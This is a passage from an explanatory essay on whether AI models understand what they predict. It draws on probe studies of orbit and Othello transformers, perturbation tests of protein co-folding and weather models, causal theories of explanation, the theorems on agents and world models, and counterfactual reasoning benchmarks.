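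Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. A simple case is a counter that starts at the first of five positions on a line and moves left, moves right or stays put. The network sees only lists of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the counter at position 2, so the two lists belong to the same state. The probe works as follows:

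1. Assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random.
2. Label 100 lists of moves with the number for the position where they end, and fine-tune the network on them, which means training it a little further.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to new lists.
4. Repeat with fresh random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network has learned that a list of moves amounts to a position, two lists that end in the same place should always get the same label. Lists that end in different places should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues therefore compute two scores:

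respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

Both measures are necessary, because a network that labels everything 0 always gives the same label to positions that share a state, but it can't tell different states apart. Even a perfect learner would give different positions the same label half the time, since the randomly assigned labels often match. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

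For the orbits, they simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

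In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine everything that follows. These quantities vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict random weighted sums of them, then checked whether orbits in similar states got similar answers. The networks often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

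They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance between them. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the force can't be worked out from positions alone. They therefore supplied two true forces from every test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They then used software to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, it found cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The five samples they tried produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's.

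A control predicted each force by averaging the two known cases with the most similar masses and distances. The software recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover it. The comparison somewhat favors the control, which received the masses directly, while the network had to infer them.

### Enough of the board to know the next move

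Vafa and colleagues also trained several types of network on the counter and on the board game Othello, and the networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both. With five positions on the line, the next move each network rated most likely was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory with each input, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high when the line had only two positions and fell as the line got longer.

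In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and the state is the position of all the discs. After the networks were trained on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves, their top prediction was a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. On the probe, the networks were also worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on these pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves, and every other network had a similar gap.

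We should expect this, because training penalises a network only for predicting the next move badly. A transformer goes through the whole list of moves again for each prediction, so it can ignore a disc that doesn't affect the current move and still take account of it later. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only enough of the board to work out the next legal moves.

The Othello results are weaker evidence than they look, because Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on networks that started from random weights and received only the fine-tuning, with no earlier training on games.

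| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Correct about which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on games first | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Not trained first | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |

The untrained transformer has the better probe scores, but it is much worse at learning to tell which colour has more discs, which depends on the whole board. Training on games evidently gave the other transformer something useful that the probe missed. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on three such tasks. They give the size of the correlation but not its sign, and it is negative when recalculated from their published scores. The network with by far the best combined score, an untrained one, did worst or nearly worst on all three tasks. The problem may be the ratio they used to combine the two scores, which becomes very large when a network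 distinguishes almost every pair. The orbit result does not depend on this ratio, and the force formulas support it separately.

### What the network contained before fine-tuning

These networks were small by current standards and were trained only on coordinates or moves, so they may be poor evidence about systems trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the true force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

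The probe also requires the analyst to choose the states in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A low score shows that the network does not generalise by those states, but it may have found others that work just as well. For a planet affected only by its star's gravity, the state could instead be the size, shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit and its position on that ellipse. These are enough to calculate every later position without considering force.

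In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer learns roughly this when its inputs are suitable. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which start out unrelated even when they represent neighboring positions. After training, it had only a blurred map of space, on which a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. Without a good map, it could not work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little random noise added during training, and these networks predicted better.

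They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's laws need only two, because for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends only on the star's mass and the planet's current position. When a network could use only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. When it could use 100 positions, the results were reversed, with about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The network that had learned the ellipses predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors.

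The better predictor was again the less fundamental model, as in Shmueli's example of the omitted cause. Nothing in the training data favored a more fundamental model, since each simulated planet was pulled only by its star, and an ellipse fits such an orbit exactly. Newton's law would help if another star passed by and disturbed the planets. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that had learned the force would perform better in unfamiliar conditions, but they present this as speculation.

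Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, which is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged, and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal values. On 50 new sets of orbits, the estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The formula they extracted from the unchanged network contained the correct 1/r² term, plus some incorrect terms. They attribute the drop in correlation to the fine-tuning examples, in which every star had the same mass, although masses had varied widely in the original training. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened the network's record of speed and distance but not its record of mass.

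Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, none of Internò and colleagues' networks learned to predict the explosion well, and a weighted sum recovered almost nothing about the star's energy. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned about the energy during the test itself. The results also depend on the number of examples. When Vafa and colleagues raised that number from 10 to 500 in Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing state rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

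However, being able to read the force from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes stricter criteria. A simple function must recover the state of the world from the network's activity, and no equally simple function may recover it from the raw input, since the input would then already contain the state in an accessible form. The results of Internò and colleagues meet the second condition fairly well, since a weighted sum of the raw positions correlated with the force at only 0.45. Researchers should also alter the representation and check whether the output changes accordingly. Accuracy is not enough for a world model on this definition, because a program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses by looking it up in a table of every possible game.

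The two camps are partly measuring different things. Internò and colleagues show that the network contains information about the force, and Vafa and colleagues show that the network doesn't use it when it has to learn a related task from a few examples. Similarly, most teachers would not say that a student understands a formula if she has it in her notes but never applies it to a new problem. But the test is unfair if training the network on those few examples erases the information.

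The two measures can also agree. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on the Rubik's Cube and made some of them predict both the next move and the state of the cube. Those networks represented the cube better and gained more from further training, especially on hard positions. How much researchers build into a network also matters. Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity in 2023 from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its structure. Vafa and colleagues cite this as a promising approach. The work by Lemos and colleagues shows that a neural network can represent the law, but not that prediction alone will lead to it.

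Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that some researchers use the term for a representation that exposes the entities and mechanisms behind what a system observes, while others use it for anything that generates accurate predictions of the future. The team puts understanding first and treats prediction as a way to check it. In their usage, a video generator could produce lifelike scenes and still be a poor world model if it wrongly predicted what would happen when someone acted in the scene.

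### Proteins with their binding sites removed

Testing a network on altered inputs doesn't require fine-tuning it. A chemist can change a molecule in a way that must matter under the laws of physics, and see whether the model's prediction changes. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. These models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it, as many drugs do. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of ligands within two ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38 per cent for the previous best.

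Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. They replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and all four models still put the ATP in the same place. They then filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, leaving no room for the ATP. The models changed their predictions somewhat but kept the ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. Replacing each amino acid with a dissimilar one also made little difference.

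They repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 known protein-ligand pairs. In more than half of the cases that the model had originally predicted correctly, it put the ligand in the same place after they had destroyed the binding site. The results were similar for MEK1, a protein that none of the models had seen in training, although RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to place the ligand properly even in the intact protein.

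Masters and colleagues checked the predictions against a detailed simulation of the forces between atoms. The simulation put the ATP in the intact pocket 61 per cent of the time and in the glycine pocket 42 per cent of the time, so predicting that it would stay in the glycine pocket was not clearly a mistake. The other two changes are much stronger evidence, because the ATP never stayed in either of those pockets in the simulation.

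The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups that stop glucose from bonding to its protein, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the glucose stayed bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group and left only after the second was added. When they made the negative end of the ATP strongly positive, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, which is the right direction because like charges repel. The other two models hardly moved it.

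Much of the failure probably comes from the models' input. Most of them look up related proteins, and a protein with eleven changed amino acids still has the same relatives, so most of the input stays the same. But a chemist who looked at the altered pocket would see that the ATP no longer fits. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with unaltered proteins in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They tested four leading models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended, and concluded that the models largely memorise ligand positions. A drug designer should therefore trust the models less for new ligands and pockets, which she most wants to know about, than for ones like those already on record.

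### Weather models under artificial disturbances

AI weather models have done better on altered inputs. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, which was trained only on past weather and contains no physics equations. They started it from an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day, and added a local disturbance. The effects spread outwards at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to appear all over the world at once, because nothing in the training ruled that out.

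In one test, the researchers lowered the pressure in one region of the upper air and set every wind disturbance to zero. Air first flowed towards the low pressure, then the Earth's rotation turned it until, after about six hours, it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure, as winds outside the tropics do. In another test, they placed a weak area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Disturbances of less than about 5 hectopascals did not develop, and stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a storm that had grown rapidly with moisture died away, as it should, since hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour.

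Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model run on the same disturbances, so the agreement is only qualitative. Even so, the results are strong, because we would have no reason to expect a model that had only memorised weather maps to get them right.

Cruder disturbances gave mixed results. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports the effects of adding heavy random noise to the starting state. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Pangu-Weather settled on unrealistic weather, and the noise badly disrupted GraphCast and AIFS. No real atmosphere looks like these noisy starting states, so failing this test counts less against a model than failing one of Hakim and Masanam's would have.

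Long runs of weather models show a clearer gap in their physics. In the real atmosphere, the pressure at each height almost exactly supports the weight of the air above. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that this balance breaks down over time in GraphCast, AIFS and three other models. In a two-year run, GraphCast's temperatures left their physical range on day 414. They stayed within it when the researchers restored the balance and limited the humidity at each step. The models had evidently learned the balance well enough for forecasts of a week or two, but not as a law that always holds.

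Hurricane forecasts are a harder test than ordinary weather forecasts, because hurricanes are rare and make up only a tiny part of the training data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based system on the tropical cyclones of 2025. Google DeepMind's FGN, one of the AI models, gave a higher probability than the physics-based system to the storm's actual path for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms the researchers could score. The AI models' advantage was also larger around the storms than over the world as a whole.

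The same models made the strongest winds too weak. But once Chalumeau and colleagues had allowed for the overall difference in strength, the models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure, in which storms with lower central pressure have faster winds. FGN did so even though its training scored each variable at each place separately and never directly rewarded it for matching wind to pressure. Older models, at least, also predict rare storm paths poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but missed the sudden turns of storms such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

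Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors don't grow explosively in AI weather models. They also trained some of these models to run backwards and estimate past weather from the present. This should be practically impossible for more than a short time, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier weather. Simulations based on equations break down quickly when run backwards, but the AI estimates stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Making a weather model more faithful to physics can also make its forecasts worse.

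They explain both oddities by the same gap in the training data. A model trained on data that leave out small, fast motions still learns how those motions affect large ones on average, but it avoids the rapidly growing errors that come from simulating them. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The one-hour version learned from data spaced more closely in time, and its small errors grew in a way much closer to those in a physics-based model. But its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. The 24-hour version forecasts better partly because it lacks this rapid error growth, which is a real feature of the atmosphere.

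## Testing understanding with interventions and counterfactual questions

To test whether a model would respond correctly to a change, Masters and colleagues filled a protein's pocket with bulky amino acids, and Hakim and Masanam removed the moisture from a simulated atmosphere. Some philosophers think that understanding consists of the ability to predict the effects of such changes. If so, forecasts of undisturbed events are a poor test of it, because people can forecast a system well without knowing what any change to it would do, and vice versa.

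### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, identify understanding with the ability to make correct "what-if" inferences. An engineer understands why a bridge fell if she can say whether it would have stood under a lighter load, what would happen to a similar bridge if its owners replaced the steel, and how to prevent another collapse. She understands more if she can answer more such questions, or answer them more precisely. Her answers have to be right, so feeling that she understands isn't enough. They add that we judge understanding by such answers, even when someone needs a good mental picture to produce them, as a teacher judges a pupil's understanding without looking into the pupil's mind.

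Their account builds on Woodward's theory of explanation. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) holds that a relationship between two variables is explanatory if people could in principle use it to control one by changing the other. The change has to be an intervention, so a drug trial doesn't properly test the drug's effect if doctors give the drug to healthier patients, or if patients recover because they know they are being treated. But it doesn't matter if treated patients end up with fewer bacteria than untreated patients, because killing bacteria may be how the drug works.

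Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions. The link between barometer readings and storms is not invariant in this sense. He thinks explanations need invariant relationships but not laws.

In Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, the example is an equation for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

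U stands for everything the equation leaves out. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, another 3 litres of water would have made the plant about 6 centimetres taller. If differences in soil, light and seed make U vary by 40 centimetres from plant to plant, a gardener who uses the equation will forecast heights badly. The equation still explains part of a plant's height, because it correctly gives the effect of a change in water.

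Hitchcock and Woodward consider this a shallow explanation. The equation fails if the gardener pours on all the water on the last day of the growing season, whereas a theory of how plants grow should cover that case too. They count an explanation as deeper when its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes. Galileo's law of falling bodies gives the right time for a fall from 10 metres or 20, but not for a fall on Mars. Newton's theory covers Mars because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables. Depth and accuracy can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward think this is common in biology and the social sciences, where a rule fitted to one narrow domain often describes it more accurately than a deeper theory does.

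They also exclude rules that give the right answer only at scattered points, which they compare to a broken watch that is right twice a day. An explanatory rule has to hold for every value in some range around the actual one. What-if tests of understanding should therefore include many small changes as well as a few striking ones.

Chen and colleagues call accounts like this ability-based, and contrast them with model-based accounts, on which understanding depends on what a system has inside it. Deutsch's oracle is a hard case for an ability-based account, since it correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account partly answers this by also requiring someone who understands to know how to bring about a result she wants. The oracle can't tell an engineer which of 10¹⁰⁰ possible spaceships to build. But with enough time the engineer could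 ask about them all, so on this account the difference between having the oracle and understanding is one of degree.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe them with examples like these:

| Level | Activity | Quantity | Example |
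|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | P(y ∣ x) | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | P(y ∣ do(x)) | If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The notation do(x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x. The counterfactual quantity is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′.

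What Bareinboim and colleagues call a structural causal model determines the answers at every level. It has an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes and unmeasured background factors, and a probability for each combination of background factors. To answer a question about association, we work through the equations as they stand. For an intervention on X, we replace X's equation with the chosen value and work through the rest. For a counterfactual, we first infer the background factors in that case from what actually happened, then give X its imagined value and work through the equations again.

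In one of their examples, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of those who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of the others, so learning that a patient is taking it should make a forecaster more hopeful about him. But only 25 per cent of patients would survive if physicians gave it to everyone, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to no one. The counterfactuals show that the physicians chose well, since the drug would have saved only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died and killed about 90 per cent of those who survived.

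Anyone who has the equations can work all this out, but people usually have only data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. A complete record of what happens when nobody interferes is never enough to determine the results of every intervention. The results of every possible experiment are almost never enough to answer every counterfactual question, meaning that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a system in which Y always takes whatever value we give X, because we then know what Y would have been in every past case.

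The proof assumes a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, and no causal loops. The theorem also covers only what can be learned from data alone. Researchers who add an assumption, such as a diagram of which variables affect which, can often calculate the effect of an intervention from observations. The theorem therefore shows only that causal knowledge has to come partly from something other than data at the level below.

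### Different systems with the same data

Suppose an engineer has recorded the state of a valve and a warning light every hour for years. The valve is open half the time, and the light is on half the time. In 90 per cent of the records, the light is either on with the valve open or off with the valve closed. If she sees that the valve is open, she should give the light a 90 per cent chance of being on. Her predictions have an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always predicting one half, so her R² is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

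Now she forces the valve open. If the valve controls the light, the light will be on with probability 0.9. If the light controls the valve, for instance through a device that opens the valve when the light comes on, forcing the valve open won't affect the light, which will be on with probability 0.5. The same is true if something else controls both. Her records fit all three arrangements equally well, and another ten years of the same records wouldn't help. Forcing the valve open at 20 randomly chosen times would probably show whether it controls the light. Her forecasting score would be 0.64 under any of the arrangements, so it can't be used to judge whether she knows how the machine works.

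Experiments can leave a similar gap. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may reverse everyone's outcome, killing those who would have recovered and saving those who would have died. Bareinboim and colleagues use these two possibilities to show that trials don't settle counterfactuals. If a patient took the treatment and died, he would have died anyway in the first case, but the treatment killed him in the second. No trial of the treatment in the whole population, however large, can distinguish the two cases.

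The difference could matter a great deal, because if the treatment reverses outcomes and doctors can tell the two types of patient apart, they can save everyone by treating only those who would otherwise die. If a gene distinguished the two types, separate trials for people with and without it would show that everyone with the gene recovers if treated and dies if not. Hempel expected someone to find a hidden condition like this for skin cancer. Once the condition is known, experiments on a group can answer a question about a single case. Until then, even Deutsch's oracle couldn't answer that question from trial results alone. We would have to describe the patient in enough detail to ask the oracle about an exact duplicate.

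### A drug that barely improves a forecast

An ordinary drug trial is the clearest case of understanding without accurate prediction. Suppose researchers give a drug to 10,000 people chosen at random from a group of 20,000 and leave the rest untreated. If 100 of the treated people and 200 of the untreated people fall ill, the drug has cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

A forecaster who doesn't know who took the drug gives everyone a 1.5 per cent chance of illness, and her squared errors add up to 300 × 0.985² + 19,700 × 0.015² = 295.5. If she learns who took it, she gives the treated people a 1 per cent chance and the others 2 per cent, and the total falls to 295.0. Her R² is then 0.5/295.5, or about 0.17 per cent. She would still be hardly better at naming the people who will fall ill than if she had never heard of the drug, and her best guess for each of the 20,000 people is that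 they will stay well.

Yet this is the knowledge a doctor needs. The gap of 100 cases is nearly six times as large as the gap that chance typically produces, so she has good reason to think the drug works. In a city of a million people, giving it to everyone instead of no one would prevent about 10,000 cases. By contrast, suppose a rash appeared a week before the illness in half of the people who were going to fall ill, and in nobody else. The rash would predict illness with an R² of about 0.5, nearly 300 times that of the drug, but covering it with make-up would not prevent any cases.

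A follower of Hempel could correctly reply that the doctor predicts groups very well, and that without those predictions nobody should believe her. But as with the tutoring programme, R² for individuals barely reflects how well she predicts groups. Her knowledge is still worth having, even though R² here is less than a tenth of the 0.02 in that example.

He could also reply that the doctor understands very little. She knows one fact about one dose and may not know how the drug works. Hitchcock and Woodward would agree that her explanation is shallow. She can't say what twice the dose would do, whether the drug would work in children, or what would happen if the microbe changed. The tuberculosis physician knows how an antibiotic kills the bacterium, so she can answer more such questions and understands more, though this may not improve her forecasts for individuals.

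The trial also doesn't show what the drug does to each person. Out of every 10,000 people, the drug may prevent 100 cases and cause none, or it may prevent all 200 and cause 100 new ones. Both possibilities, and any combination in between, fit the trial results equally well, so the doctor can't tell whether the drug harms anyone.

### Whether competence requires a model of the causes

People can show that they understand a system by acting well in it, without answering any questions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. A decision's regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision. Suppose someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide without further training. Richens and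 Everitt proved that if the agent's regret stays small for a large enough set of interventions, we can use its decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent always decides perfectly.

An agent's bets can reveal whether the engineer's valve controls the light or the light controls the valve. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether the light is on, without seeing it. We tell it that with probability q someone has forced the light off, and that otherwise someone has forced the valve open. If the valve controls the light, the light is on with probability 0.9 × (1 − q), which is more than one half when q is below 4/9. A perfect agent will therefore bet that the light is on until q reaches 4/9 and then switch, and we can calculate the 0.9 from the point at which it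 switches. If the light controls the valve, the light is on with probability 0.5 × (1 − q), so the agent will bet that it is off whenever q is above zero. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly find the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes.

Their conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well after every mixture of simple interventions on any of the variables in its environment, including ones it can't observe.
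- Its decisions don't change the part of the environment that determines how well it does. A forecaster or a doctor making a diagnosis fits this description, but a driver doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so the agent can't succeed by always doing the same thing.
- The environment isn't one of a few in which causes happen to balance so exactly that changing them makes no difference to any decision.

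Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax the assumption about decisions, which they made to simplify the proofs.

They conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. The AI models that left ATP in a destroyed binding pocket don't contradict this, since they did badly after an intervention and so don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't imply that those systems lack a causal model, because its conclusion is only about agents that succeed. There is no reason to think that any existing system succeeds after every intervention on a real environment.

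Regret compares an agent with the best possible one. The doctor who gives everyone the drug has no regret, though she can't predict who will fall ill. Unlike raw accuracy, then, a test based on regret doesn't penalize an agent for failing to predict events that nobody could have forecast. However, a small regret can hide ignorance. A doctor who had never heard of the drug would have only one extra case of illness per 100 patients, and if we allow that much regret, her decisions can't show whether she knows that the drug works. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that weak causal relationships disappear from the reconstructed model as the allowed regret grows.

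Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a robot moving around a building. They give the agent goals made up of several steps, up to n of them, such as reaching one room, then picking something up, then finding an engineer. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that a perfect agent would. Anyone who can see its choices can then work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

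√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door with probability P. We offer it a choice between two goals: opening the door at most 30 times in 100 presses, or opening it more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows whether P is below or above about 0.3. We can estimate P by varying the threshold until the robot's choice changes. If P is one half and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the formula allows an error of up to about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that handles long tasks must therefore have learned in some detail how its environment behaves.

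The same isn't true of an agent that optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect such agent need not contain any information about the size of these probabilities. It only has to identify the action most likely to work, and a ranking of actions doesn't determine any of their probabilities. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the next move in Othello often recovered only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

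Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and probabilities that don't change over time, where the agent can see the whole state and can always get from any state to any other. They tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less capable agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

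The model in this theorem is predictive and need not be fully causal. If the valve and the light always change together between observations, an agent can know exactly how its actions affect the pair without knowing which controls the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals in the same environment. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore does not settle the dispute over whether a network that encodes the force of gravity also uses it.

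These theorems make it reasonable to infer understanding from very broad competence, but applying them is difficult because it requires knowing how well a perfect agent would do. Researchers can calculate this in a simulated environment, but nobody knows it for a hospital or an economy, just as nobody knows the best achievable forecast of a child's grades. An agent with a poor record may be doing nearly as well as a perfect agent would in a difficult environment, or much worse than one would in an easy environment.

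### Invented worlds with known answers

Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers test AI systems on samples of what-if questions. To grade the answers, they need to know which are correct, but nobody can observe the answer to a counterfactual about a real case, as Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). One solution is to ask about an invented world whose rules the researchers know.

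*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested understanding by changing the rules of familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, 5 + 6 is 12, because eleven is one nine and two ones. A language model that has learned how addition works should be able to adapt, while one that has memorised sums from the internet should answer 11. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the researchers gave 11 tasks of this kind to GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. They also checked separately that a model had grasped the changed rule. The models usually beat chance but did much worse than under the ordinary rules, which suggests that they had learned a mixture of general procedures and habits tied to familiar cases.

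The researchers called these tasks counterfactual, but they are closer to interventions, because solving them requires working out what follows from a new rule, not what would have happened in a particular past case. The gap in scores doesn't by itself show that the models lack the general idea, since most people who understand addition are also slower and less accurate in base 9. The models are long out of date, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

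*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer programs to separate interventions from true counterfactuals. For example, a program might take an input x, add a hidden number r and double the sum. In an interventional question, the model is told that r is 5 and must give the output when x is 5, which is 20. In a counterfactual question, the model is not told r, only that the program returned 16 when x was 3, and must say what it would have returned if x had been 5. To answer, it must work out that r was 5 and then run the program again. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on interventions but answered fewer than half of the counterfactuals correctly. Models without training in long reasoning mostly scored below 10 per cent on counterfactuals about programs with one type of loop, though they could exceed 70 per cent on the matching interventions.

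This is good evidence that the two abilities differ, and it fits Pearl's ordering. The missing skill is inferring the background factors from what happened, as doctors and accident investigators must do. *TempoBench* (2025) reports a related weakness. Its puzzles use small artificial machines that move between states as inputs arrive, and a model must identify which inputs caused a given output. The researchers can prove the correct answer for every machine. Language models were good at simulating a machine forwards but poor at identifying causes, and they tended to solve the causal puzzles by simulating everything. Training on the puzzles improved causal reasoning in open models, so the weakness isn't permanent.

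Questions about an invented world, however, may not test what researchers intended. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on CounterBench Alpha, a set of counterfactual questions on which guessing is right half the time. With a one-word prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent without extended reasoning and 50 per cent with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49 and 52 per cent. GPT-3.5, a far weaker model, scored 49 per cent. A random forest, the voting decision trees that Breiman used on hepatitis patients, scored 79 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open language model, reached 72 per cent after the researchers trained it on 4,000 examples.

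The random forest probably found regularities in the way the researchers' software generated the questions, and the retrained language model may have done the same. The forest's score therefore doesn't show that it reasons better about counterfactuals than GPT-5.5. The newest models' chance-level scores are also suspicious, because much older models answered a fair share of the questions about programs, where a lucky guess is rarely right. The one-word prompt, or something about the questions themselves, may explain the low scores. Before treating a benchmark score as evidence for or against understanding, we need to know how well a method that clearly understands nothing does on the same questions.

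Even a flawless test in an invented world shows only that a model can reason from known causes, because the question, or a program the model can read, contains all the rules. A physician's main difficulty is that she doesn't know all the causes. A model might answer every question about artificial machines correctly and still be wrong about what an antibiotic does.

### Answers from people, publications and future experiments

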